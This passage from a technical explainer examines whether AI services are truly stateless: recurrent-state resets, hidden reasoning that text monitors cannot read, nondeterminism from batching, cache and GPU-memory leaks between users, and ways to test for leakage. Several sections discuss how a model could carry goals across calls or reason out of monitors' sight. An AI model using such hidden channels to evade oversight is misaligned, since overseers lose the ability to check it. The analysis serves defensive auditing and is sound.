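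*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) avoids the choice by computing the starting state from the query. The first step of every call overwrites the old state, so the model needs no separate reset.

### Training from non-zero states

Research on long texts has revealed a drawback of starting every training text from a zero state. Recurrent models can in principle process texts of any length, but many get much worse at predicting the next token once a text runs past the length used in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute this to training on short texts from a zero start, which exposes the model only to states that arise early in a text. Past the training length, the model has to work from states unlike those it was trained on. In one Mamba-2 model, the spread of the values in the state nearly doubled between token 2,048, where its training texts ended, and token 8,192.

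They tested this explanation by training existing Mamba-2 models from non-zero states for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training. Starting from random noise slightly helped a model with 370 million weights and did nothing for larger ones. Matching the noise to the average and spread of real final states greatly improved the models with 370 million and 780 million weights, but the one with 1.3 billion still failed. Starting each text from the final state of an unrelated text worked for every size, up to 32,000 tokens, as did splitting long texts into chunks and starting each chunk from the final state of the previous one. With 500 steps, models originally trained on 2,000 tokens worked on 128,000.

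Because an unrelated text worked as well as a long one, the gain must come from training on realistic states. If a stateless service fails to reset the state between calls, a model trained only from zero states will probably start to produce visibly worse text once the calls add up to a few thousand tokens, and someone may notice. A model trained on leftover states will keep producing good text, so the fault could go undetected for much longer.

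Information left over from an earlier call would also still be usable. In one test, the researchers hid a five-digit number in a long text and asked the model for it. After training with the matched noise, the model with 780 million weights found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. Without a reset between calls, a number from one customer's query could appear in another customer's answer about 250,000 tokens later.

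Training from other texts' states does not itself break Bengio's rule, which applies to the finished model. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu started a tenth of the training texts from a zero state so that the model would still work with no prior context, as it would need to in a stateless service. Random starting states are a poor choice for these models after training, because predictions for the first tokens became significantly worse when the researchers added noise to the starting state during testing.

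### Recurrence within a call and across calls

The rule forbids carrying a recurrent state past the end of a call but doesn't limit recurrence within the call. A model could update its state a million times while estimating a single solubility and still comply. Bengio and colleagues want their system to deliberate by taking a variable amount of time to generate explanations, arguments and proofs before it settles on a probability. They compare this to slow, careful human thinking, which they contrast with quick intuition.

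The effect of a reset therefore depends on where a call ends. Suppose the chemist's follow-up, "and in ethanol?", goes to a recurrent model. The software can reset the state and process the whole conversation again, or keep the state and process only the new words. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic. If the conversation so far is (1, 2) and the new message is (3), the example network gives 0.5 × 2.5 + 3 = 4.25 either way.

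If the query is the whole conversation, both methods meet the condition for statelessness, and the saved state is just a shortcut. If the query is only the new message, whose answer from a fresh start is 3, the second method violates the condition. In practice, an operator can search a transcript, show it to a reviewer or delete a line from it, but can't do any of this with a recurrent state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu point out that there is no straightforward way to remove an earlier part of a text from the state once the model has processed it.

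A designer could also comply with the rule in name only, by declaring a month-long session to be one call. The state could then hold anything for a month without being reset. The limit on query length in the 2026 definition of the Predictor prevents the most obvious version of this, because new observations cannot keep arriving indefinitely. It does not limit how long the model may compute on a query it already has, so a developer who wants short-lived states must also limit computation.

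### Hidden reasoning within a call

Companies also monitor what a model is doing during a call by using software, often another language model, to check its written reasoning for signs of trouble. Looping moves some of the work out of the text and into arrays of numbers. Geiping and colleagues' model has only eight layers, but with 32 passes through its four-layer core, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation before the model outputs anything. Doubling the passes raises this to 260 layers without adding any weights. Geiping and colleagues consider it an advantage that such a model may capture reasoning that is hard to put into words, but a monitor that reads only text can't check that reasoning.

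This became a public controversy in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) and other outlets covered a report that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth. The commentary *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the reported design resembles Geiping's. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. Astra's safety card, as quoted by Gizmodo, nevertheless reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

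The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping deserves special blame. Repeated layers add hidden computation before each token, but so do ordinary layers, and a bigger model without loops would also need fewer written steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives some support to both sides. It found that models that are better at predicting text in general reason better without written steps, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Avoiding loops would therefore at best slow the trend toward reasoning without written steps.

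The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracks the trend in pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

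Resetting recurrent components at the start of each call does not make the reasoning within a call easier to follow. A stateless model can still do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down, and an assistant that keeps plain-English notes between calls may be easy to follow even though it is not stateless. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to give explanations that people can read, but they accept that the inference machine will sometimes make good predictions that nobody can fully interpret. They propose letting users keep asking for more detailed justifications of any step.

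Resets can hinder an investigation because they erase the hidden state that investigators would like to examine after something goes wrong. One solution is to copy the state to a log that no later call can read. Another is to store only the query and any random seed, then rerun the call when someone needs to examine the state. A stateless system can reproduce the same hidden values by starting from its usual h₀, provided that its arithmetic comes out exactly the same. A stateful system would also need a record of its state when the call began.

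## Why identical queries can still get different answers

On most servers, the arithmetic behind a call does not come out exactly the same twice, even without the random choice of words. An operator can remove that randomness by setting the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the choice, to zero, so that the model always outputs the likeliest token. Commercial services still vary their answers at temperature zero, and so does open-source software running on a programmer's own machine, although a model with no memory and no random draws should give the same answer every time.

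In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the main cause to a combination of two facts: computers round their sums, and servers process different users' queries together.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the last digits of 1,253.4. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Ordinary 64-bit numbers hold about 16 digits, so

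(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, whereas

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

He took eight numbers that cancel exactly and added them up in 10,000 random orders. This gave 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Many language models round coarsely because they use 16-bit numbers, which have between two and three significant digits. Each layer also adds up thousands of products for every number it outputs. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a rounding error changed an answer. At the 280th token, a candidate token's score was 24.625 on one run and 24.5 on another. Neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.125 apart in bfloat16, the 16-bit format most common in these models, so the scores differed by the smallest possible step. This difference swapped the two leading candidates, and the texts differed from then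 on.

### From server load to a different word

One popular explanation was that parallel hardware causes the differences. A graphics chip (GPU) divides a sum among many cores, and if it added their results in the order they finished, that order would vary by chance. Horace He tested this by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result agreed to the last bit. Some operations do add results as they arrive, but answering a query with a language model rarely involves them.

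The number of queries a server handles at once varies with traffic. Fetching the weights from memory is slow, and one fetch can serve several users, so servers group queries into *batches*. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called *kernels*, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how batch size can change a result, using a sum of four numbers on a chip with two cores. If a query is alone, the kernel splits the sum so that neither core is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four queries, there is enough work to give each core whole sums, so one core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits. The split sum becomes 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. In the other order, the total rounds back to 1,000 after each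 4 is added.

The server is still deterministic in one sense, because the same batch always produces the same outputs. But the chemist's input is only one query in the batch, and the number of queries from other users changes from minute to minute.

Qi and colleagues found an exception to He's account. On an Nvidia H100 chip, one widely used attention kernel gave varying answers even when a query ran alone. The variation stopped when they turned that kernel off. Batch size is the main cause of varying answers, but engineers can't assume it is the only one.

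### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Horace He measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. Each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

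The answers diverge because each chosen token becomes input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a smaller model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Usually, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, most pairs of answers matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

How much this matters depends on the task. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of its responses changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, as one would expect if the changes were noise and not a loss of ability. But stable overall accuracy doesn't help a user whose own answer changed. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries that asked a model to call outside software and found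 two where a change in the batch led to a different call, which an agent could then act on.

### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if a query gets exactly the same output bits regardless of the batch's size, its other contents and the query's position in it. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) states this definition formally. Operations that process each number separately are generally batch-invariant already, but He had to change three others because they involve long sums.

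Normalisation divides each of the numbers representing a token by the square root of the average of their squares, so the kernel has to add up the squares. It normally gives each token's sum to one core, but when there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits each sum across several cores to keep them all busy. The simplest remedy is never to split a sum. This leaves some cores idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

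Matrix multiplication takes up much of a model's running time. The kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core, which does all the additions for it. For small batches, standard software may split those additions among several cores or switch to a chip instruction that adds in a different order. To keep the order fixed, Horace He used one tile size and one instruction for every batch, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

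Attention, the operation that refers back to earlier tokens, is harder to keep consistent. Its sums run over the stored keys and values, so they get longer as the text does and often have to be split. A typical kernel splits each sum evenly into as many pieces as it takes to keep the chip busy, so 1,000 stored entries might become four pieces of 250. With different traffic, the number of pieces might change. Horace He fixed the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

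Attention also lets earlier calls affect the rounding directly. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. With an empty cache, a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If an earlier call has left 80 of those tokens in the cache, they take three blocks and the remaining 48 take two, so the additions are split across five blocks and happen in a different order. A cache can therefore change a later answer even when every value in it is correct. He's solution is to put the new keys and values into the cache first and then sum over the whole cache in the usual blocks.

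### Deterministic serving and its cost

The first version of He's batch-invariant kernels was slow. An eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. An improvement to attention reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

Other groups quickly built on the work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different answers to the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero if a seed is set so that the random draws repeat.

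SGLang's deterministic mode initially did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or models spread over more than two chips. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a mixture-of-experts example, but the mode is still off by default. The equivalent feature in vLLM, the other leading open-source server, is also off by default. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is in beta, and its developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the model and calls the added overhead for attention negligible.

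Answers can also vary when a model is spread over several chips. Each chip computes part of a sum and the chips then combine their parts, so the number of chips affects the order of additions, just as the number of cores does. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of chip count and batch size. With ordinary kernels, one model gave twelve different answers to each problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to about eight. Zhang and colleagues then arranged every sum as a fixed tree, so that the computer always adds a to b, c to d, and then the two results, whether one chip does all the additions or two chips share them. With this change, the model gave the same answer to each problem under all twelve combinations.

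These methods slow down every query in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 users, but only about 415 when one of them required a deterministic answer. Their alternative generates text with the usual fast kernels, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of requests never needed this correction.

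Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size fixed. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates text in a batch of 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. This works because most standard kernels treat every place in a batch alike when the batch size is fixed. It wastes computation on a quiet server, where nearly all the places hold dummy tokens.

In Detent (November 2026), Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast kernels and fix in advance the few settings that the server would otherwise choose based on the batch.

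| Measured by | Method | Time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | First batch-invariant kernels, after improvement | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode in 2025 | 1.34 times on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same answer on any number of chips | 1.22 to 1.63 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes in 2026, on four chips | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
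| Xin and colleagues | Detent, on four chips | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The rows come from different models, chips and workloads, so they don't form a ranking. Some of the worst results for the built-in modes also come from overload, where a slow server's queue keeps growing. Still, the last row is evidence that repeatable answers can be practical, since an operator who tunes the settings to the expected traffic can get them with 4% to 17% more time per token.

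### When other users' queries affect routing

In the cases so far, other people's queries affect an answer only by changing the order of additions. In mixture-of-experts models, they can have a larger effect. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. In the standard design, a token goes to the few experts with the highest scores. Those scores depend only on the token's own text, so other users' queries can change the choice only if two experts' scores are so close that a rounding error reverses their order.

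Some servers running mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert may take, so that a popular expert doesn't hold up the rest. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) sets the limit at a multiple of the average load. If 64 tokens each go to one of 8 experts, the average is 8, and a multiple of 1.25 gives a limit of 10. Under one of the rules it considers, an expert processes the first 10 tokens and discards the rest. Whether a token gets its expert then depends on the queries ahead of it in the batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) demonstrates an attack in which one user fills up an expert to keep another user's tokens out. The last query in the batch is the most exposed, and the attack failed to cause an error when the target came first.

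The influence can also carry information. In another design, each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, and some tokens get no expert. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker can exploit these dropped tokens as a side channel between users.

More recent work deliberately makes routing depend on the batch to save time. In a model with 128 experts that uses 8 per token, a batch of 16 tokens needs about 82 different experts if the choices are evenly spread, and the server must fetch the weights of each one. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each token only its first few choices and fills its remaining places with experts that the server is already fetching for other tokens.

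Suppose the chemist's token normally uses its three highest-ranked experts, and the ranking is A, B, C, D, E, but the server guarantees only A. If other users' tokens require B and C, the chemist's token gets A, B and C as usual. If they require D and E, it gets A, D and E. If there are no other tokens, it gets only A. This method cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39% on one model and 15% on a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) similarly selects one set of experts for the whole batch.

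Batch-invariant kernels cannot remove this dependence, because it isn't a rounding error. Xin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if each output depends mathematically on its own input alone. They also point to a less obvious violation of this condition. Some servers compress numbers to 8 bits using one scale for the entire batch, so a large value in a stranger's query can change how the chemist's numbers round. Giving each token its own scale, or fixing the scale in advance, avoids this. An engineer who wants a stateless service would similarly have to turn off capacity limits and shared routing.

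### When the server makes the difference

Even a query processed alone can get a different answer if it reaches a different machine. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three overlapping bugs.

One bug sent some requests for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A second bug, a faulty setting on one type of chip, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question could have Thai characters in the middle.

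The third bug involved a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and for certain models. Whether the bug appeared also depended on unrelated operations before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround had hidden it since December 2024. Engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

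Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the routing bug had sent a request to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Someone who had just received a degraded answer could therefore predict that the next would probably be degraded as well, which the text of the next query alone would not have revealed. So the service was not stateless, even though the model itself carried nothing over from one query to the next.

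### Noise that can hide a leak

Most variation of this kind is noise. An answer that changes because other people happened to be online carries no plan from earlier calls. The variation can still slightly violate the exact condition for statelessness. Some calls in a batch began earlier and are still running, so a log of recent traffic helps to predict the batch size, and therefore the answer. Someone could in principle signal this way deliberately, by flooding a server or leaving it quiet, much as Lampson's confined program signalled by varying the load on its machine. Such a channel would be slow and unreliable, and so poorly suited to carrying a goal from one query to the next.

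The 2025 version of Bengio's rule is harder to satisfy, because it requires identical calls to give identical results. A Predictor that outputs one number is less likely than a chatbot to break it. If the Predictor rounds its probabilities to 8 binary places, neighbouring values are 1/256 apart, and an error of 0.00001 changes the reported value in only about one query in 390. But if it writes out arguments before answering, one different word can lead to a different argument and a noticeably different probability.

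This variation is a bigger problem for anyone checking for real memory. In Xin and colleagues' test, changes in load altered the wording of 60% of the answers. An engineer who repeats a query after a suspicious call and gets a different text therefore learns almost nothing, and a leak that altered one answer in a hundred would be lost among the other changes. Anthropic's bugs were far cruder, yet they still looked like "random, inconsistent degradation" and got past the company's routine evaluations. Batch-invariant serving removes the variation caused by load, so a single difference again points to stored state or a fault.

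Comparing answers to identical queries is valid only if everything else about the system stays the same. Xin and colleagues' outputs match bit for bit only with the same model, software, chips and settings. The operator's engineers can arrange that, but an outside auditor who sends queries over the internet usually can't tell which machine answered. The auditor would need the operator to disclose the configuration or run the test for them.

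## Caches, uncleared memory and tests for leakage

An outside auditor also can't see most of the places where a service keeps information between calls. Resetting the model clears its recurrent state, but servers save parts of the computation for reuse, graphics chips keep data in memory until something overwrites it, and programs exchange data over connections that many users share. Engineers have found leaks between users in all three places.

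### Reusing the computation for a repeated opening

*Prefix caching* is the reuse of saved key-value states. If the chemist's employer puts the same 3,000 tokens of instructions before every question, the model can start processing at token 3,001 on every call after the first.

This works because, in chat models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The chemist's new question therefore can't change the keys and values of the instructions that precede it. A different word near the start of the instructions would change nearly everything after it, so the server can reuse only the part before the first difference. Anthropic tells customers that caching doesn't change the response.

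Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found a small exception at OpenAI while testing a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, which makes tiny changes visible. When they sent the same text repeatedly, the fast, cached responses differed from most of the slow ones by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each number. They suspect that the cache stored its values with fewer digits. A difference that small would rarely change a word of a chatbot's answer, but it means that an earlier call affected a later output.

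The cache has a much larger effect on timing. The server skips 3,000 tokens of work, so the answer starts sooner. Many providers also report how many tokens came from the cache, because they charge less for those. A customer can infer from either signal that somebody recently sent the same opening. The model receives neither signal unless the scaffold measures the delay and puts it in the next query. Timing leaks therefore mainly threaten privacy, and are a poor way for a model to pass a goal to its later calls.

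In their survey of memory designs, Zhoubian and colleagues class key-value caches as "transient computational states", not as storage. That description fits a cache that the software discards after each answer better than one it keeps for hours. OpenAI originally removed every entry within an hour of its last use. Entries can now last much longer, and customers can't clear them manually. On OpenAI's newer models, customers can avoid the cache by choosing to mark what the server saves and then marking nothing.

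### Reusing an old answer for a similar question

Some services go further and reuse old answers without running the model. *MemBoost* (2026) describes this method, called *semantic caching*. The software stores past questions with their answers and converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new question's list is close enough to an old one's, the user gets the old answer. A chemist who asks about ethanol could receive an answer about methanol that the model wrote for someone else.

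*TweakLLM* (2025) tested GPTCache, a program that reuses a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one, on pairs of similar questions from Quora. With a similarity threshold of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match, about 10% of the reused answers did not properly address the new question.

Such error rates depend heavily on how the test questions are labelled. For *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), human reviewers and a language model rechecked reused answers that were wrong according to the labels. On three sets of questions, an estimated 81% to 88% of these answers were fine. One supposed error was reusing an answer between "citi double cash credit card login" and the same words in a different order. If the labels behind the 10% figure were equally unreliable, the real error rate would be between 1% and 2%.

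Even a semantic cache that never returned a wrong answer would break the condition for statelessness, because its answer to the chemist depends on which similar question someone asked first. Storing answers only for word-for-word repeats avoids that problem, but it is harmless only if the model is deterministic. If the model chooses words at random, anyone who saw the first answer can predict exactly what a repeat of the question will return, as with the program that tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever.

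### An audit of 17 providers

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to language models to see which ones cached prompts and whether different customers shared a cache. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters long, so a match with anyone else's text was practically impossible.

One user sent a prompt between 1 and 25 times. Another user then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, which was likely to hit the cache, and measured the time to the first token. The researchers sent a new random prompt to produce a miss. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order and compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the point where two sets of measurements are furthest apart. For example, if 80% of the likely hits but only 30% of the misses arrive within half a second, the gap at that point is 50 percentage points. The researchers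 reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

They first acted as both users from one account, then from different accounts in the same organisation, and then from unrelated organisations. They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of those shared a cache between unrelated organisations. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models, they found sharing only within an organisation. This matched the companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the method works. A single test cost less than $9.

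Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

About a year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) ran a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between strangers who connected directly. Strangers did share a cache when both went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' queries to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials, so each provider treated all OpenRouter customers as one organisation. The sharing stopped when the customers supplied their own credentials. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later tested 28 of OpenRouter's model listings and found that one account could use another's cache on 12 of them.

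These results concern leaks between customers, which a provider can fix while still letting each customer's own calls share a cache. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang and the provider Fireworks all offer customers a stricter setting that limits reuse to a single request, but using it gives up the savings.

Sun and Xiao propose keeping the shared cache but hiding its effect on timing. Their system uses the saved values, then delays the response until it would have been ready without them. The customer waits longer, but the company still avoids repeating the computation. In tests on eight servers, the system kept up to 98% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), an observer's ability to tell a cache hit from a miss scored at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection.

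They also looked for a modern version of Lampson's last example, in which a program signals by loading the machine. They sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token one to the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and timed other short requests sent around the same time. The long prompt clearly delayed its own response, but the other requests showed no effect beyond ordinary noise. Other researchers have detected such effects in laboratory set-ups, so a company running its own small server can't assume it is free of them.

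### Memory that nobody cleared

Graphics chips have a small, fast scratch area called *local memory*. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that some chips did not clear it between programs. They ran a program that filled local memory with a known number, then ran a second that should have had no access to the first one's data, and checked whether the number was still there. They tested 11 devices and found leftover data on some from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. On a large AMD chip, a single chatbot query exposed 181 megabytes, enough for another program on the same machine to reconstruct most of the answer.

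A correctly written model server writes to memory before reading from it, so data left from one call should not affect the next answer. But a bug in one kernel could carry old values into a new call, and clearing the memory protects against that too.

Apple fixed the flaw in some newer processors, and Qualcomm released an update for some devices. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes an optional mode in which programs take turns on the chip and the driver clears leftover data between turns. AMD began releasing it in May 2024, though some products didn't get it until 2025. Administrators have to turn it on, and it slows down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once.

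Memory also has to be cleared before another program can run. Sorensen and Khlaaf noticed that one existing driver for AMD chips wiped local memory, but as a separate job, so another program could run before the wipe. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the new mode runs programs one at a time and clears memory between jobs.

In February 2025, AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* reported the same problem in *global memory*, the chip's much larger main memory, which AMD's Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear. AMD fixed this with driver updates.

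### Other people's chat titles

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used to fetch user data from a cache. The library reused a pool of connections to the cache for different requests. If a request was cancelled after it was sent but before the reply arrived, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection received it.

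Usually the mismatch caused an error, but sometimes the leftover reply was the type of data the new request expected, and ChatGPT displayed it as if it belonged to the new user. The bug became noticeable when a change to OpenAI's server caused a sudden increase in cancelled requests. It may also have exposed payment details, though not full card numbers, of 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

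OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and patched the library. It also added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it, which would catch a mix-up whatever its cause. The language model had no part in the failure. If a similar bug put another user's conversation into a query, the service would leak data even though the model handled the query statelessly.

### A test for statelessness

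An engineer who controls a service can look for many such leaks in a single experiment by sending the same query after different histories and comparing the answers and timings. For the chemist's question, the options might be an empty history, the stranger's poem, a thousand routine queries, and a request to remember a code word. In each trial, the engineer restarts the service from the same saved copy, runs a history chosen at random and asks the chemist's question, then records the answer, the delay before the first token and any reported count of cached tokens.

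The random order prevents changes in traffic from looking like memory. If all the trials with the poem ran in the morning and all the others in the busy afternoon, the afternoon answers would be slower for reasons unrelated to the poem. Fahey dealt with this by alternating expected hits and misses, so that both ran under the same conditions.

The restart is necessary because the engineer's own test may leave the opening of the chemist's question in the cache, and that could be why the next response is fast. An auditor who can't restart the service can use new random text in each trial, as Gu and colleagues did.

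A test that finds no leakage is informative only if it could have detected leakage. Sun, Cai and colleagues checked this with four requests in sequence. Customer A sends a long random text, B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated text. If the provider reports cached tokens for B's first request and A's repeat, but not for the other two, the customers share a cache. If it reports them only for A's repeat, the cache was working but B could not use it. If it reports none even for A's repeat, the cache never worked during the trial, so B's result is uninformative. An engineer testing for statelessness can similarly run the experiment on a copy of the system with a deliberate fault, such as a recurrent state that the software doesn't reset, and check that the test detects it.

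It also helps to measure several things, because response times alone can miss a cache. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache from response times, although DeepSeek's own token counts showed that their queries were hitting it. In one of Fahey's tests on Groq, responses that used the cache took 0.77 seconds on average, longer than the 0.46 seconds for those that did not.

### How many trials

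Suppose the service is deterministic and a leak changes 1% of the answers that follow a certain history. Each trial then has a 99% chance of missing it, and the chance that n independent trials all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. After 100 trials, this is still 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once, the engineer needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07,

which means 299 trials. A leak that changes one answer in a thousand requires 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number is 3 divided by the rate of the leak.

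These figures hold only if a single changed answer proves a leak. If answers also vary because of random word choice or server load, the engineer needs far more trials. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the chemist half the time, and an earlier call raises this to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the engineer needs about 39,000 trials for each of the two histories. Deterministic serving can therefore be worth using during testing, even if the operator turns it off afterwards.

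### Why testing isn't enough

No number of identical answers can prove that a service is stateless. If 299 trials with a particular history show no change, a tester can be fairly confident that this history alters fewer than 1% of answers, but the trials provide little information about other histories. For example, a service might change its behavior after someone sends a particular password of eight random lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than six years, even if the tester knew the password's length.

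The test also covers only the queries and conditions the engineer chose. A leak might affect questions about ethanol but not water, appear only when the server is full, or start a week after the call that caused it.

Inspecting the architecture can cover every possible sequence of earlier queries at once. The engineer lists every place that a call can write to, including the key-value store, any recurrent state, the random number generator, caches and log files, then shows that the software restores each one before the next call or that no later call can read it. For example, an eight-letter password sent in one call can't trigger anything in a later call if no record of it remains that the later call can read. The unwinding theorem likewise replaces a check of every possible history with a check of single steps.

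Making the weights read-only removes the largest place where a model could store something. The operator can keep the weights in a file that the serving program has no permission to change, and can compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, before and after a day of calls. If the two checksums match, the calls almost certainly didn't change the weights. If a model adjusts its weights while answering, the operator needs to reset them instead.

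The operator can also start a new process (a running copy of the program) for each call and end it after the answer. The operating system then reclaims the process's ordinary memory, including any variable that the inspection overlooked. A full restart is slow for a large model. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take 28 seconds to load at 5 gigabytes a second. A practical compromise is to keep the read-only weights loaded and restart everything else.

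Starting a fresh process does not clear data stored outside it. LeftoverLocals could read data left in graphics memory by another process, even across containers, which isolate software more strongly. Caches on other machines and user databases also keep their data. The operator has to clear the graphics memory, turn off shared caches and limit what the process can reach over the network.

Inspection can fail too, because reviewers may misunderstand the code or overlook part of it. The ChatGPT bug was in a widely used library that OpenAI had not written, and it appeared only when requests were cancelled at a particular moment. Repeated tests on a busy server, with many cancelled requests, would have been more likely to find it than a review of OpenAI's own code.

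## The safety argument against persistent state

Clearing caches, restarting processes and fixing the order of additions all cost an operator speed or money. Bengio and colleagues want a stateless system anyway, because of what they think a dangerous AI system needs. Their reasoning is spread over several parts of the 2025 paper. Put together, it runs:

1. Loss of human control requires an AI system that combines affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.
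2. A goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of the goal it has chosen.
3. Persistent state also contributes to situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is using or testing it, and can hide misaligned goals.
4. A stateless system keeps no state from one query to the next.
5. So a stateless system lacks goal-directedness, and with it one of the conditions for losing control.

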